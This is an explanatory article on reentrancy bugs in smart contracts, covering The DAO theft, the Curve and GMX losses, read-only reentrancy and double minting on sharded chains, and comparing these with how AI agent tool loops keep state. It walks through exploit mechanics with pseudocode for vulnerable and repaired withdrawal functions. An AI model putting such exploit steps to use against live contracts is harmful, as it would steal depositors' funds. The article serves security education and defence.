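# Reentrancy in smart contracts as a model for AI agents that re-enter their own tool loops

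## Smart contracts, AI agents and the idea of re-entry

A reentrancy bug occurs when a program starts again before its earlier run has finished, while its records are out of date. The bug is best known from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Attackers have used it to withdraw the same deposit several times. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Like a smart contract, an agent hands work to code that its developer does not control and then continues from the result. This similarity raises the question of whether agents can fail in the same way.

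### Contracts, calls and transactions

A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep identical copies, and Ethereum is the one people use most for smart contracts. The word "contract" has no legal meaning here. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* defines a contract as code (its functions) and data (its state) at a particular address on the chain. The contract also has a balance in ether, Ethereum's currency.

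The same page has an example contract that sells cupcakes like a vending machine, starting with a recorded stock of 100. Its purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. It then subtracts the cupcakes from the machine's stock and, on the next line, adds them to the buyer's. Between those two lines, the records are wrong. During a first sale of one cupcake, for example, the machine has 99 at that point and the buyer still has none. Programmers call a condition such as "the entries add up to 100" an invariant, meaning that it should hold whenever no operation is half done. The temporary error does no harm in this contract because no other code can run between the two lines.

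An external call, which runs code that the calling program does not control, can change that. *Expressions and Control Structures*, part of the manual for Ethereum's main programming language, Solidity, warns that such a call hands control to the called contract, which may then do almost anything. It may even call back into its caller before the first call has returned, which is known as a callback. If the cupcake contract called the buyer's code between its two lines, that code would run while one cupcake was missing from its records.

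According to *Mastering Ethereum* (Parisi, Mazza and colleagues, 2025), only a transaction can change the chain's state or start a contract. The book defines a transaction as a signed message from an externally owned account, the kind that a user controls. One contract may call a second, which may call a third, and all of these calls belong to the original transaction.

A transaction is atomic, however many contracts it involves. *Mastering Ethereum* explains that the network records the changes only if the whole transaction finishes without an error. Otherwise the transaction reverts, meaning that all its changes are undone, and the sender loses only the fee for the computation. If a buyer sends half an ether for a cupcake, the payment fails the contract's first test, the purchase reverts, and the stock stays at 100. An error in a single call undoes the changes made by that call and by every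 call inside it, then passes up to the caller, which normally fails too. But the caller can catch the error and continue, so a successful transaction may contain a failed call.

"Atomic" can refer to two properties, and the difference between them is central to reentrancy. Engineering LibreTexts' *Atomicity* defines an all-or-nothing action as one that, from its invoker's point of view, either completes or leaves things as though it had never begun. Its example of an action without this property is a bank transfer in which the power fails after one account is debited but before the other is credited. Before-or-after atomicity prevents interference by requiring everything else to happen entirely before the action or entirely after it. Ethereum transactions have both properties with respect to one another, because failures roll back and nothing runs in parallel.

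This offers less protection than it seems to. *A concurrent perspective on smart contracts* (acolyer, 2017), a summary of a paper by Sergey and Hobor, calls the idea of "atomicity for free" deceptive because results can still depend on the order in which transactions reach the chain. Reentrancy exposes another gap, inside a single transaction. While a function waits for its external call to return, no other transaction can run, but the called code can, because it belongs to the same transaction. Rollback doesn't necessarily help, because the network rolls back a run that ends in an error, and a run that exploits a reentrancy bug may end without one.

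### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. *How tool use works*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model uses a tool by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model stops emitting tool calls.

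The example tool in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* creates calendar events. Suppose the agent also has a tool that lists a day's events, and someone asks it to find half an hour on Thursday afternoon for a call with Dana.

1. The software sends the model the user's request, together with descriptions of the two tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call that asks for Thursday's events.
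3. The software queries the calendar and finds meetings from 1:00 to 2:00 and from 3:00 to 5:00.
4. The software sends the model a new request containing everything so far: the user's words, the tool call and the list of meetings.
5. The model responds with another tool call, to create an event at 2:00.
6. The software writes the event to the calendar, receives a confirmation and sends the whole record to the model again.
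7. The model responds with a sentence reporting the time of the call. The response contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The software called the model three times and each tool once, and each model call returned before the next tool ran. The model's response is complete in step 2, and step 4 is a new request. A contract's function is paused partway through during an external call, but no model computation is paused while the calendar service is working. Only the task is unfinished. If something re-enters an agent of this kind, it therefore re-enters the task, or the loop that carries it out, rather than a model computation in progress.

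Real tasks run longer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent-building kit that can chain dozens of tool calls, with no limit unless the developer sets one. When a model requests several tools at once, the kit can run read-only tools side by side, but it runs tools that modify state one after another to avoid conflicts. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, with an iteration limit.

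Tools can also come from outside the agent's own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. For example, an agent can use it to reach a database or a browser through a server that someone else may have written.

### Where an agent keeps its state

Unlike a contract's records, which are stored at its address on the chain and are subject to the chain's rollback rules, an agent's state is not all stored in one place.

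Part of it is the conversation history, which is why the software sends the whole record again in steps 4 and 6. The history grows with every tool call and result. When it nears the model's input limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation.

Saved memory outlasts a single run. It includes notes the agent writes to files, standing instructions the software reloads with each request, and saved sessions. A developer who resumes a session gets back its full history, including the record of the agent's actions.

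The rest of the state is in outside services. The event at 2:00 exists in the calendar, and the history holds only the calendar service's confirmation. The list of Thursday's meetings is also a copy, made when the agent checked the calendar. If a colleague books 2:00 just after step 3, the history still shows that time as free. A record that no longer matches what it describes is called stale state, and nothing in the basic loop refreshes it.

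These stores also fail separately. If the software crashes after step 6, the event stays in the calendar. Restoring an earlier copy of the history does not remove it, so someone has to write code that does. The calendar task is therefore atomic in neither sense, because it can stop half done and other people can change the calendar while it runs. A smart contract platform provides rollback and limits interference to one kind, but an agent developer starts without either guarantee.

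### From reentrant code to reentrancy bugs

In systems programming, reentrancy is a desirable property. Other code can safely start a reentrant function again before its earlier run has finished. The classic risk is an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, run a short routine called a handler, and then go back.

A function that swaps two values is not reentrant if all its runs share one scratch variable. To swap 10 and 20, it copies the 10 into the scratch variable and puts the 20 where the 10 was. If an interrupt arrives then, and the handler uses the same function to swap 1 and 2, the scratch variable is left holding a 1. When the first run resumes, it copies out the 1 instead of the 10, and the 10 is lost. Giving each run its own scratch variable makes the function reentrant.

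An ordinary lock, which makes a second run wait for the first, would not solve the problem. The handler would wait for the interrupted run to release the lock, but the interrupted run cannot resume until the handler finishes.

Rickard's *Reentrancy Attacks* compares this older sense with the one in smart contracts, where "all state is global state". A contract's stored records are like the shared scratch variable, because every run of the contract reads and writes the same ones. Contracts have no interrupts, but the external call plays much the same part. It is worse in one respect, because an interrupt arrives at an arbitrary moment, while whoever wrote the called contract can decide exactly what it does when it gains control.

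By the summer of 2016, "reentrancy" had become the name of a hazard. That June, an attacker used the bug to drain The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts*, published in July 2016, says that Ethereum's contracts lack concurrency but are exposed to "its cousin, reentrancy". Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips' *Known Attacks*, an early guide for contract programmers, lists "Reentrancy" under race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of events. According to the guide, the first version that people noticed involved functions that outside code could call repeatedly before the first call had finished. Solidity's *Security Considerations*, part of the official manual, now has "Reentrancy" as a heading in its list of pitfalls.

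"Reentrancy" has thus gone from naming a safety property to naming a bug. In the older sense, a contract with a reentrancy bug is not reentrant. "Re-entry" is the safer term for starting a function, a contract or an agent's task again before its earlier invocation has finished, because it doesn't imply that the result is safe or harmful.

### Iteration, recursion and re-entry

Iteration repeats a step, and each pass ends before the next begins. For example, a program that totals a column of prices finishes adding one price before it moves to the next.

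A recursive function calls itself. For example, a function can count the files in a folder by counting those at the top level and then calling itself on each subfolder. The outer call has not finished when the inner one starts, so recursion is a special case of re-entry. Recursion is usually harmless because the programmer planned for it and each call keeps its own total.

Re-entry in general doesn't require such a plan. Suppose a function issues numbered tickets. It reads the next number, 7, from a shared record, notifies an outside display program, prints the ticket, and only then changes the record to 8. If the display program responds by requesting its own ticket, a second run begins while the first is still waiting. The second run reads 7, prints a ticket and returns. The first run then prints its ticket, so two tickets carry the number 7. This bug requires both re-entry and an out-of-date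 record. If the function had changed the record to 8 before notifying the display program, the same re-entry would have produced tickets 7 and 8.

By this test, the ordinary agent loop is iteration. In the calendar task, the listing tool returned before the model requested an event, and the creating tool returned before the model wrote its answer. Running read-only tools in parallel is not re-entry either, because overlapping lookups do not start the task again. An agent can repeat its loop a hundred times without re-entering anything, even if it lists Thursday's meetings each time.

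An agent re-enters its task when something starts the task again before an earlier run has finished. This could happen if a tool called the model before returning its own result. Re-entry is a reentrancy bug only if the new run relies on records that the earlier run has not yet updated. Agents repeat actions, trust old observations and take in text from programs that their developers did not write. Any of these can cause a failure that resembles the contract bug, so the question is which agent failures also share its structure.

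## How a reentrancy exploit works in a smart contract

The standard example of a reentrancy bug is a contract that pays a depositor before it records the payment. *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (Abraham, Golan-Gueta and colleagues, 2018) traces the execution of such a contract with two depositors, one of whom takes all the money.

### Withdrawing the same deposit twice

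The contract records a credit for each depositor and the balance of ether that it holds. Two other contracts have deposited 100 ether each, one for an honest client and one for an attacker, so the balance is 200. Depositors take out their money through a function that works like this:

```
withdrawAll(depositor):
1    amount = credit[depositor]
2    if amount > 0:
3        balance = balance - amount
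4        depositor.pay(amount)
5        credit[depositor] = 0
```

Line 1 looks up how much the contract owes the depositor, and line 2 checks that the amount is more than zero. Line 3 reduces the contract's ether balance, which Ethereum does automatically when ether leaves the contract. Line 4 is the external call, which sends the ether and, because the depositor is also a contract, runs the depositor's code. Line 5 clears the debt.

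The invariant is that the credits add up to the balance. Every withdrawal temporarily breaks it, because line 3 lowers the balance before line 5 lowers the credit. When the honest client withdraws, its code accepts the money and returns. Line 5 then runs and restores the invariant, leaving 100 ether in the contract and 100 owed.

When the payment arrives, the attacker's code calls `withdrawAll` again. This starts an inner run while the outer run is still waiting at line 4. The inner run looks up the attacker's credit, finds 100, and pays out another 100 ether. This time the attacker's code returns without calling `withdrawAll` again, and both runs finish.

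| Moment | Balance | Attacker's credit | Client's credit | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Outer run, after line 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Inner run, after line 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Inner run, after line 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Outer run, after line 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The attacker now has 200 ether, and the contract is empty but still owes the honest client 100. The invariant is false, and no remaining code will restore it because every operation has finished. The transaction does not revert because nothing caused an error.

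The check in line 2 is sensible and ran both times, but it did not stop the theft because the credit it relied on was out of date.

Two payments empty this contract, so the attacker's code stops after one callback. A contract with more money could keep paying, because the credit would still be 100 on each further run.

### The theft from The DAO

The DAO began selling shares to the public on 30 April 2016 and collected about 11.5 million ether. Investors who wanted to leave could move their share of the money into a new contract that ran a copy of The DAO's code. On 9 June, Peter Vessenes, the founder of the Blockchain Foundation, blogged about the danger of repeated calls in contracts of this kind. Programmers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but The DAO's members had not yet approved them when an attacker used the flaw on 17 June to move 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund, into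 one of these new contracts.

The stolen ether was worth about $50 million on the day of the theft. Abraham and colleagues give a figure of $150 million, which is close to the value of the whole fund on 21 May.

The rules of the split-off contract held the ether for 28 days, so it could still be recovered. Automatic rollback had not undone the attack, and Ethereum's users argued over whether to undo it themselves. Some thought the attacker had merely used the code as written, and others wanted the investors to get their money back. On 20 July 2016 most of the network adopted a hard fork, a change that moved The DAO's ether to a recovery address from which the investors could collect it. Users who rejected the change kept running the old chain, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

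### Effectively callback-free runs

Banning callbacks would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked many ordinary transactions. Abraham and colleagues counted 274,820 runs of The DAO's contract, of which 103,064 involved callbacks, most of them harmless. They therefore looked for a condition that separates harmless callbacks from dangerous ones.

One way to judge a callback is by whether it made a difference. A run of a contract is effectively callback-free if some run without callbacks could start from the same state and reach the same final state. A contract is effectively callback-free if all its possible runs are.

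The theft in the example fails this condition. A deposit raises the balance and one credit by the same amount, and a withdrawal without callbacks lowers both by the same amount, so no series of these operations can break the invariant. The theft ends with a balance of 0 and credits of 100, so no run without callbacks could reach that state.

Checking the condition directly would mean trying every reordering of a run, and the number of reorderings grows exponentially with the run's length. Abraham and colleagues instead borrow a test from databases, which often interleave the steps of several transactions to save time. An interleaving is safe if the transactions could have run one after another with the same result. Database designers check for this by looking for conflicts between steps. Two steps conflict if they use the same data and at least one writes to it. Steps that do not conflict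 can be swapped without affecting the outcome.

Applied to a contract, the test splits a run wherever control passes to or from another contract. It then lists what each piece reads and writes. The theft has four pieces in the vulnerable contract:

| Piece, in order | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Outer run, lines 1–3 | attacker's credit, balance | balance |
| Inner run, lines 1–3 | attacker's credit, balance | balance |
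| Inner run, line 5 | nothing | attacker's credit |
| Outer run, line 5 | nothing | attacker's credit |

To remove the callback, the whole inner run must move before or after the outer run. It can't move before because it changes the balance that the outer run has already read, and it can't move after because it read the attacker's credit before the outer run set that credit to zero. Since neither order is possible, the test reports a violation.

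The repair is to move line 5 up, so that the function clears the credit before it pays:

```
withdrawAll(depositor):
     amount = credit[depositor]
     if amount > 0:
         credit[depositor] = 0
         balance = balance - amount
         depositor.pay(amount)
```

The attacker's code can still call back, but the inner run now reads a credit of zero and ends without paying. The outer run doesn't read or write anything after the callback, so the outcome is the same as if the inner run had started after the outer run finished. The attacker withdraws 100 ether, tries again and gets nothing.

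The old line 5 has to be moved, not just copied. If it also stayed at the end, a depositor who paid in more ether during the callback would lose the new credit when the outer run resumed.

The conflict test is stricter than the definition of effectively callback-free. Every run that passes is effectively callback-free, but a harmless run can fail because two conflicting steps sometimes give the same result in either order. However, the test is quick enough to apply while a contract is running.

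No algorithm can decide in advance, for every contract, whether all possible runs will pass the conflict test, because languages such as Solidity can express any computation. Abraham and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do this if a contract's stored values come from a finite set. Callbacks may nest without limit, but a checker only needs to look one level deep, because if any run violates the test, some run with only one level of callback does too.

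A contract that satisfies the condition is also easier to verify, because other contracts can affect it only through ordinary calls. Abraham and colleagues tried this on the withdrawal example with Dafny, a program that checks proofs about code. Dafny could prove the invariant for the repaired version when they assumed that runs were effectively callback-free, but not when they let the external call change the contract's records in any way.

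### Checking Ethereum's history

Abraham and colleagues built the test into an Ethereum client, the software that each computer on the network runs, and replayed the chain from its launch. They used this monitor only to record violations, although it could also have reverted them.

| Chain and period | Executions | Callbacks | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 30 July 2015 to 30 March 2017 | 81,097,421 | 128,670 | 3,315 |
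| Ethereum, 30 March to 23 June 2017 | 15,311,650 | 155,662 | 6 |
| Ethereum Classic, 30 July 2015 to 29 June 2017 | 32,494,464 | 81,731 | 2,288 |

The two chains share their history up to the fork, so the rows overlap. On Ethereum, about 1.2% of callbacks led to a violation. The DAO's original contract accounts for 3,296 of the 3,321 violations, with calls nested up to 146 deep. Several others came from contracts written to demonstrate the attack.

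Abraham and colleagues count only 10 violations in about 100 million executions as legitimate. Most came from three contracts by the company Ambisafe, which deliberately used a stored value as a lock against unexpected callbacks.

Replaying the first period took 16 hours and 17 minutes without the monitor and 16 hours and 50 minutes with it, an overhead of 3.38%. Memory use at the end was 17% higher. The replay left out network delays and kept its files in fast memory, so the monitor would probably slow an ordinary client by a smaller percentage.

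These results are good evidence that the test raises few false alarms. They are weaker evidence that it catches every attack, because nearly all the violations came from one contract and the replay could not count thefts that the test missed. The monitor also checks each contract separately, which matters for some later variants of the bug.

### Checks-effects-interactions and the reentrancy lock

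Ethereum's programmers mostly rely on defences inside the contract. The repaired `withdrawAll` follows the checks-effects-interactions rule, under which a function checks its conditions, updates its records, and only then calls other contracts. The developers of Vyper, another language for Ethereum contracts, explain that the records are then correct whenever outside code gains control, so it doesn't matter how that code calls back.

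Updating the balance before sending the payment creates a new risk, because the payment may fail after the contract has cleared the debt. *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in the software security foundation OWASP's list of contract vulnerabilities, includes a model withdrawal function that handles this. The function reverts if the transfer fails, which restores the depositor's credit. Updating first therefore depends on the platform's ability to roll back the change.

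Some functions cannot follow the rule. As Vyper points out, a function may need the result of an external call before it can work out what to record. Such a function needs a reentrancy lock, which is a stored flag that turns away new calls until the current one has finished:

```
withdrawAll(depositor):
     if locked: revert
     locked = true
     ... lines 1 to 5, in their original order ...
     locked = false
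```

When the attacker's callback re-enters the contract, the inner run now fails at the first test. If the attacker's code catches that error, the outer run continues and pays the 100 ether the contract owes. Otherwise, the payment fails and the withdrawal reverts with it. An ordinary lock would make the inner run wait, but this one makes it fail.

Both defences stop the textbook theft. Checks-effects-interactions updates the contract's records before the external call, while the lock leaves them wrong during the call and blocks callers instead. The lock therefore protects only against calls to functions that check it. Both defences also assume that the external call returns within the same transaction, which is not true on every blockchain.

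### Cross-function reentrancy and the Curve losses

The callback can go to a different function from the one that made the payment. Suppose the example contract, with `withdrawAll` in its original order, also has a function that transfers credit from one depositor to another. While the outer run is paused at line 4, the attacker's credit is still 100, and the attacker's code can transfer it to an accomplice. Line 5 then sets the attacker's credit to zero, but the contract is left holding 100 ether and owing 200, including the 100 that the accomplice can withdraw later.

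Programmers call this cross-function reentrancy. A lock on `withdrawAll` alone does not prevent it, because the attacker never calls that function twice. The transfer function has to check the same lock. Clearing the credit before paying also works, since there is then nothing to transfer.

In Vyper, a programmer could make functions share a lock by marking them with the same lock name. The compiler, which translates source code into the instructions that Ethereum runs, chose where to store each lock. According to Vyper's post-mortem, the compiler made this choice incorrectly.

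In 2021, during a reorganisation of the compiler, one release let locks overlap with a contract's other stored data. The fix, in version 0.2.15, removed the check that gave all functions with the same lock name a single place in storage, so each function got its own lock. That lock still blocked a second call to the same function, but it did not block a call made while another function with the same lock name was unfinished. Contracts compiled with versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 all had this fault.

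The Vyper project had no test for cross-function reentrancy at the time, although preventing it was the only purpose of shared lock names. The developers fixed the fault in version 0.3.1 and described part of the change as an optimisation that removed unused gaps in storage. They did not recognise what the fault meant for contracts already in use, and did not notify the people who ran them. A contract's code normally does not change after deployment, so the fix did not protect those contracts.

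Several of those contracts belonged to Curve, an exchange where people trade against pools of two or more currencies. Anyone can add money to a pool and receive pool tokens, which represent a share of it. When someone withdrew money, the affected pools sent ether before they finished updating their records. The programmers had relied on the lock to make this safe.

On 30 July 2023, attackers used the gap to add money to a pool while a removal was unfinished. The pool calculated their share from totals that did not yet reflect the removal, so it issued too many tokens. In one pool, depositing 40,000 ether yielded about 32,000 tokens the first time and about 82,000 the second. The attackers then exchanged the extra tokens for other people's money.

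The next day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) put the losses at $52 million. Later figures for the four pools add up to about $62 million at prices at the time, including about $5.4 million that a friendly hacker took and returned.

In the source code of these pools, the functions shared a lock, so the fault was visible only in the compiled code or in a test that called one locked function from inside another. OpenZeppelin, a contract security company, describes a different lock that never took effect because the code set its flag on a temporary copy of the pool's record, not on the stored record. A lock is part of a program's state, so storing it incorrectly can disable it without any visible error.

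### Cross-contract reentrancy

Large applications spread their records over several contracts, and a lock in one contract does not protect the others. GMX, an exchange for betting on cryptocurrency prices, lost about $42 million this way on 9 July 2025.

BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026) describes the contracts involved. The OrderBook carried out customers' orders, the Vault held the money and the open bets, and the ShortTracker recorded the average price at which customers had bet on a fall. The Vault accepted bets only while a permission flag was on, and the normal routes into the Vault updated the ShortTracker first.

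When the OrderBook paid a customer in ether, it ran the customer's code while that flag was still on. The attacker's code then placed a bet directly with the Vault, which skipped the update. BlockSec's closer analysis shows that the paying function had a reentrancy lock, but the lock guarded only the OrderBook. OWASP's account attributes the theft to missing locks.

Each time the attacker repeated this, the recorded average fell further, until it was less than a fiftieth of its original value. GMX used that average to value its pool. For bets on a fall, it added

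size of the bets × (market price − average price) ÷ average price

to the pool's total. If the market price is 100 and the true average is also 100, this comes to zero. If the recorded average is 2, it comes to 49 times the size of the bets. Shares in the pool therefore looked far more valuable than they were, and the attacker redeemed them at the inflated price.

A test that looks at one contract at a time would have trouble detecting this exploit. The Vault had no unfinished call of its own when the attacker's code reached it, so the call was not a callback relative to the Vault. Both the unfinished operation and the invariant that the attacker broke belonged to GMX as a whole. Turning off the permission flag before paying the customer would have applied checks-effects-interactions to the whole system.

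GMX offered the attacker a 10% reward for giving the money back. DL News' *GMX exploiter returns stolen crypto after $42m hack* reports that the attacker returned more than 90% of it within days.

### Read-only reentrancy

A callback can do damage without changing anything in the contract it enters. Many contracts have view functions, which only return a value, and programmers usually leave these unlocked. If outside code calls one in the middle of an operation, the function may return a value that is wrong at that moment, and another contract may then act on it.

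ChainSecurity's *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) found this problem in Curve's pools more than a year before the Vyper losses. The problem does not depend on a faulty lock. Other applications valued a pool's tokens by calling one of the pool's view functions, which divides the total value of the pool's money by the number of tokens in existence.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 units of another coin of equal value, and has issued 200 tokens, each worth 1 ether. When someone redeems 100 tokens, the pool cancels them, sends 50 ether, and then sends 50 of the other coin. Sending the ether runs the recipient's code before the other coin is sent. While that code runs, the pool holds 50 ether and 100 of the other coin, with only 100 tokens outstanding, so the view function reports a price of about 1.5 ether. The price returns to 1 once the pool sends the other coin.

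The pool loses nothing, and its records are correct at the end. Reading the price does not change the pool's state, so its run is effectively callback-free under the definition based on final states. The loss falls on any contract that relied on the price of 1.5, for example by accepting the tokens as security for a loan. ChainSecurity found that an attacker could realistically double the reported price in one large pool, which put more than $100 million at risk in other applications. It warned the affected teams in April 2022 and published the details that October, after they had protected themselves.

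Antoine (2026) reports in *The Execution Window Your Reentrancy Guard Leaves Open* that the lending service dForce lost 1,018 ether and 1.22 million units of USX, a digital currency, although every function that changed its state had a lock. The attacker's code called dForce in the middle of a withdrawal from a Curve pool, and dForce read an inflated price from the pool. The locks didn't prevent this because nothing re-entered dForce.

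ChainSecurity gives two ways an existing lock can help against this kind of attack, so Antoine's conclusion that no reentrancy guard can stop it is too strong. The view function can revert if the lock is on, or the pool can make the lock readable so that other contracts can check it before they use a price. For pools that offered neither, most of the affected teams had their own contracts first call a low-gas function that checked the lock, and read the price only if that call succeeded. All of these remedies extend the lock to reads, while developers usually lock only functions that change state.

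Checks-effects-interactions is of limited use here. The pool calculates its value from its actual balances, so it cannot record that a coin has left before sending it. When it has two coins to send, there is always a moment when one has left and the other has not.

### How common the bug is now

The research note *reentrancy is possible whenever external calls precede state updates* puts losses from reentrancy at more than $500 million, in over 70 incidents between 2016 and 2025. It lists an $80 million loss at Fei Protocol and Rari Capital, where programmers had locked some functions but left a related one open.

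Reentrancy has fallen to eighth among OWASP's ten main contract vulnerabilities for 2026. Zealynx, a security firm, reports that the ranking draws on 122 incidents from 2025, with losses of about $905 million. The GMX theft equals just under 5% of that sum, before subtracting the money that was returned.

Smaller reentrancy attacks still occur. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) covers eight attacks from the last full week of March 2026, with total losses of about $1.53 million. One was a reentrancy theft of about $11,000, while flaws in business logic and token design led to far larger losses.

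Earlier that month, Solv Protocol, a service that issues tokens backed by bitcoin, lost 38.0474 of its SolvBTC tokens, worth about $2.7 million. Halborn, another security firm, explains that one of Solv's contracts issued tokens twice for the same deposit, once in the function that took in the deposit and once in a callback that the transfer triggered. Verichains' *Solv Protocol Hack Analysis* describes the flaw only as resembling reentrancy. That caution seems justified because, although the callback did re-enter the contract before the deposit was complete, the loss came from both pieces of code issuing tokens rather than from a check against an out-of-date record.

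## Reentrancy when calls do not return at once

On some blockchains, an external call does not return within the transaction that made it. These chains divide their contracts among separate groups of computers, called shards, to handle more traffic. A contract that needs something from another shard sends a message and keeps serving other callers while it waits for the reply. Those other callers can trigger a reentrancy bug even if the contract that received the message never calls back.

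### One call, two messages

The Internet Computer, one of these blockchains, treats every call between contracts as a request followed by a later response. A function that makes one external call therefore runs in two pieces, or message handlers. The first ends by sending the request, and the second starts when the response arrives. According to Internet Computer's *Properties of Message Executions on ICP*, a contract runs only one handler at a time. If a handler crashes, the platform discards that handler's changes but keeps those of earlier handlers. Each handler is therefore atomic, but the whole function is not. Breitner (2021), who helped design the platform and Motoko, one of its languages, describes programming with such calls as "error-prone" in *How to audit an Internet Computer canister*.

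The tutorial site RareSkills demonstrates the effect with a counter that starts at 0. A function adds one, calls a deliberately slow contract that takes about 13 seconds, and then adds one more. Anyone who reads the counter during the wait sees 1. If another user adds one during the wait, the counter is at 2 when the function resumes and at 3 when it finishes.

NEAR, another sharded blockchain, works similarly. NEAR's guide to reentrancy attacks tells programmers to assume that anyone can run any of a contract's public functions between the contract's request and the response. The security firm Sigma Prime says that gap lasts one or two blocks.

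MultiversX offers synchronous calls, which return at once, as on Ethereum, but work only within a shard, and asynchronous calls, which return later but also work between shards. MultiversX's *SC to SC Calls* uses the word "reentrancy" only for synchronous calls and says it is impossible with asynchronous ones, but then warns of "a similar problem" before the response arrives. The disagreement is about vocabulary, because an operation waiting for a response has not finished, so starting it again is re-entry.

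In the documentation of all three platforms, "callback" means the handler that processes the response. That handler is the contract's own code resuming, whereas the callback in The DAO theft was outside code calling in.

### Minting twice from one deposit

The Internet Computer has a token called ckBTC that people can exchange one for one with bitcoin. A contract called the minter takes in the bitcoin and has the tokens created. *Combating Reentrancy Bugs on Sharded Blockchains* (Marić et al., 2025) uses a simplified minter to explain the bug.

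In simplified form, the minter keeps a list of the deposits for which it has issued tokens. When a depositor requests tokens, the minter checks that the deposit is not on the list, then calls the ledger, a separate contract, to create them. When the ledger confirms, the minter adds the deposit to the list. The invariant is that the tokens in existence never exceed the bitcoin the minter holds.

Suppose someone deposits one bitcoin and then calls the minter twice. Call A has two handlers. A1 checks the list and sends the request, and A2 receives the confirmation and updates the list. Call B has the same two, B1 and B2. If A1 and A2 both run before B1, then B1 finds the deposit on the list and stops, so the depositor has one token, as intended.

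The platform may also run the handlers in this order:

| Handler | What it does | Deposit on the list afterwards? | Tokens requested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Finds no entry for the deposit, requests a token | No | 1 |
| B1 | Finds no entry for the deposit, requests a token | No | 2 |
| A2 | Adds the deposit to the list | Yes | 2 |
| B2 | Adds it again, which changes nothing | Yes | 2 |

The depositor now has two tokens for one bitcoin. As in the textbook theft, the check ran both times against an out-of-date record. The conflict test of Abraham and colleagues would also reject this run. Call B cannot move before call A, because A1 read the list before B2 wrote to it, or after call A, because B1 read the list before A2 wrote to it.

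Trusting the called contract does not prevent this kind of reentrancy. The ledger carried out the minter's request and never called the minter. The depositor needed only two ordinary calls and no contract, and an impatient user who pressed a button twice could trigger the same sequence by accident.

Marić (2025), in *Yet more code conformance checking*, reports that the real minter had a reentrancy bug, potentially worth millions to an attacker, which the team found and fixed.

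### What Ethereum rules out

On Ethereum, A and B would be separate transactions, so B could not start until A had updated the list. The minter could run again in the middle of A only if the ledger, or something the ledger called, called it back. An Ethereum programmer looking for this bug can therefore concentrate on the places where a contract hands control to code that might call it back, whereas on the Internet Computer every wait is a possible point of re-entry.

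But Ethereum's guarantee covers only a single transaction, and some tasks need two. Sergey and Hobor examined BlockKing, a gambling game on Ethereum. When a player paid to enter, the contract stored the player's address and the current block number, asked a service outside the chain for a random number from 1 to 9, and ended the transaction. The service fetched the number from a website and delivered it in a new transaction, possibly several blocks later. The player won if the random number matched the last digit of the stored block number.

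BlockKing stored only one player's details at a time. If three people entered before the first answer arrived, each new player's details overwrote the last, and the third player got all three draws. A single draw wins one time in nine at best, but three draws win about 30% of the time. The fault arose between transactions, although each one was atomic and no callback in the usual sense occurred. The minter's fault similarly arises between its handlers.

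### Updating records first, with no rollback

Checks-effects-interactions stops the double mint. If A1 adds the deposit to the list before it sends the request, B1 finds the entry and stops. But if the ledger rejects the request, the list shows the deposit as paid when the depositor has received nothing. An Ethereum contract could revert the whole transaction. On the Internet Computer, A1 has already finished and its changes are permanent, so A2 has to contain code that removes the deposit from the list. Rejection is a real possibility because the platform itself may reject calls when it is busy.

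Code that restores a balance after a failed payment is easy to get wrong. RareSkills advises programmers to reduce the balance before sending a payment and, if the payment fails, to read the balance again and add the amount back. Its sample code reads the balance again but adds the amount to the balance from before the deduction. If the balance was 100 and a withdrawal of 30 fails, the function leaves 130 instead of 100.

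The right order of updates also depends on which way the money is going, and updating the record first can be a bug when a contract takes a deposit. NEAR's guide describes a contract that takes a deposit of 10 NEAR, the platform's currency, and immediately credits the user with 10. The contract then sends the money to a validator, a business that earns interest on it. The user can withdraw the credited 10 before the validator responds. If the call to the validator then fails, the 10 NEAR come back to the contract, and NEAR's documentation says programmers should return such money to the user manually. A contract that does so without checking for the withdrawal pays the user twice.

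A contract should subtract from balances before an external call and add to them afterwards, so that a user can never withdraw money whose status is uncertain. NEAR's guide concludes that a contract should never update balances before an external call, which is right for additions but too broad for deductions. *Inter-canister call safety*, a guide for Internet Computer programmers, recommends reducing the sender's balance before a transfer. If the response handler crashes after an early deduction, the balance may be too low, which the operator can notice and correct. If the contract had planned to deduct afterwards, the same crash would leave the balance showing money that is gone.

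Sometimes the contract cannot tell from the response whether to undo anything. The Internet Computer lets a caller limit how long it will wait, with a default of 300 seconds. A caller that uses this option may receive an error that means only that the outcome is unknown. The payment may have gone through, and any real response is lost. Undoing the deduction risks paying twice, while keeping it risks not paying at all. The sample code in *Inter-canister call safety* does not account for this, since it sets a time limit and then refunds the sender after any error. Waiting without a limit avoids the ambiguity, but a contract that never replies can then keep its caller waiting forever, and the operator cannot safely upgrade a contract with a call outstanding.

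### Locks that stay closed

On Ethereum, a contract sets and releases its lock in the same transaction, so a crash in between also clears the lock. On the Internet Computer, the first handler sets the lock and the response handler releases it. If the response handler crashes, the platform undoes the release but keeps the lock set.

Even a lock that works can be a nuisance. An Ethereum lock is on for part of one transaction, so unrelated users never encounter it. A lock that stays on while a contract waits for a message would turn away everyone else, perhaps for minutes. Programmers therefore often lock out only the caller whose request is under way:

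```
claim(deposit):
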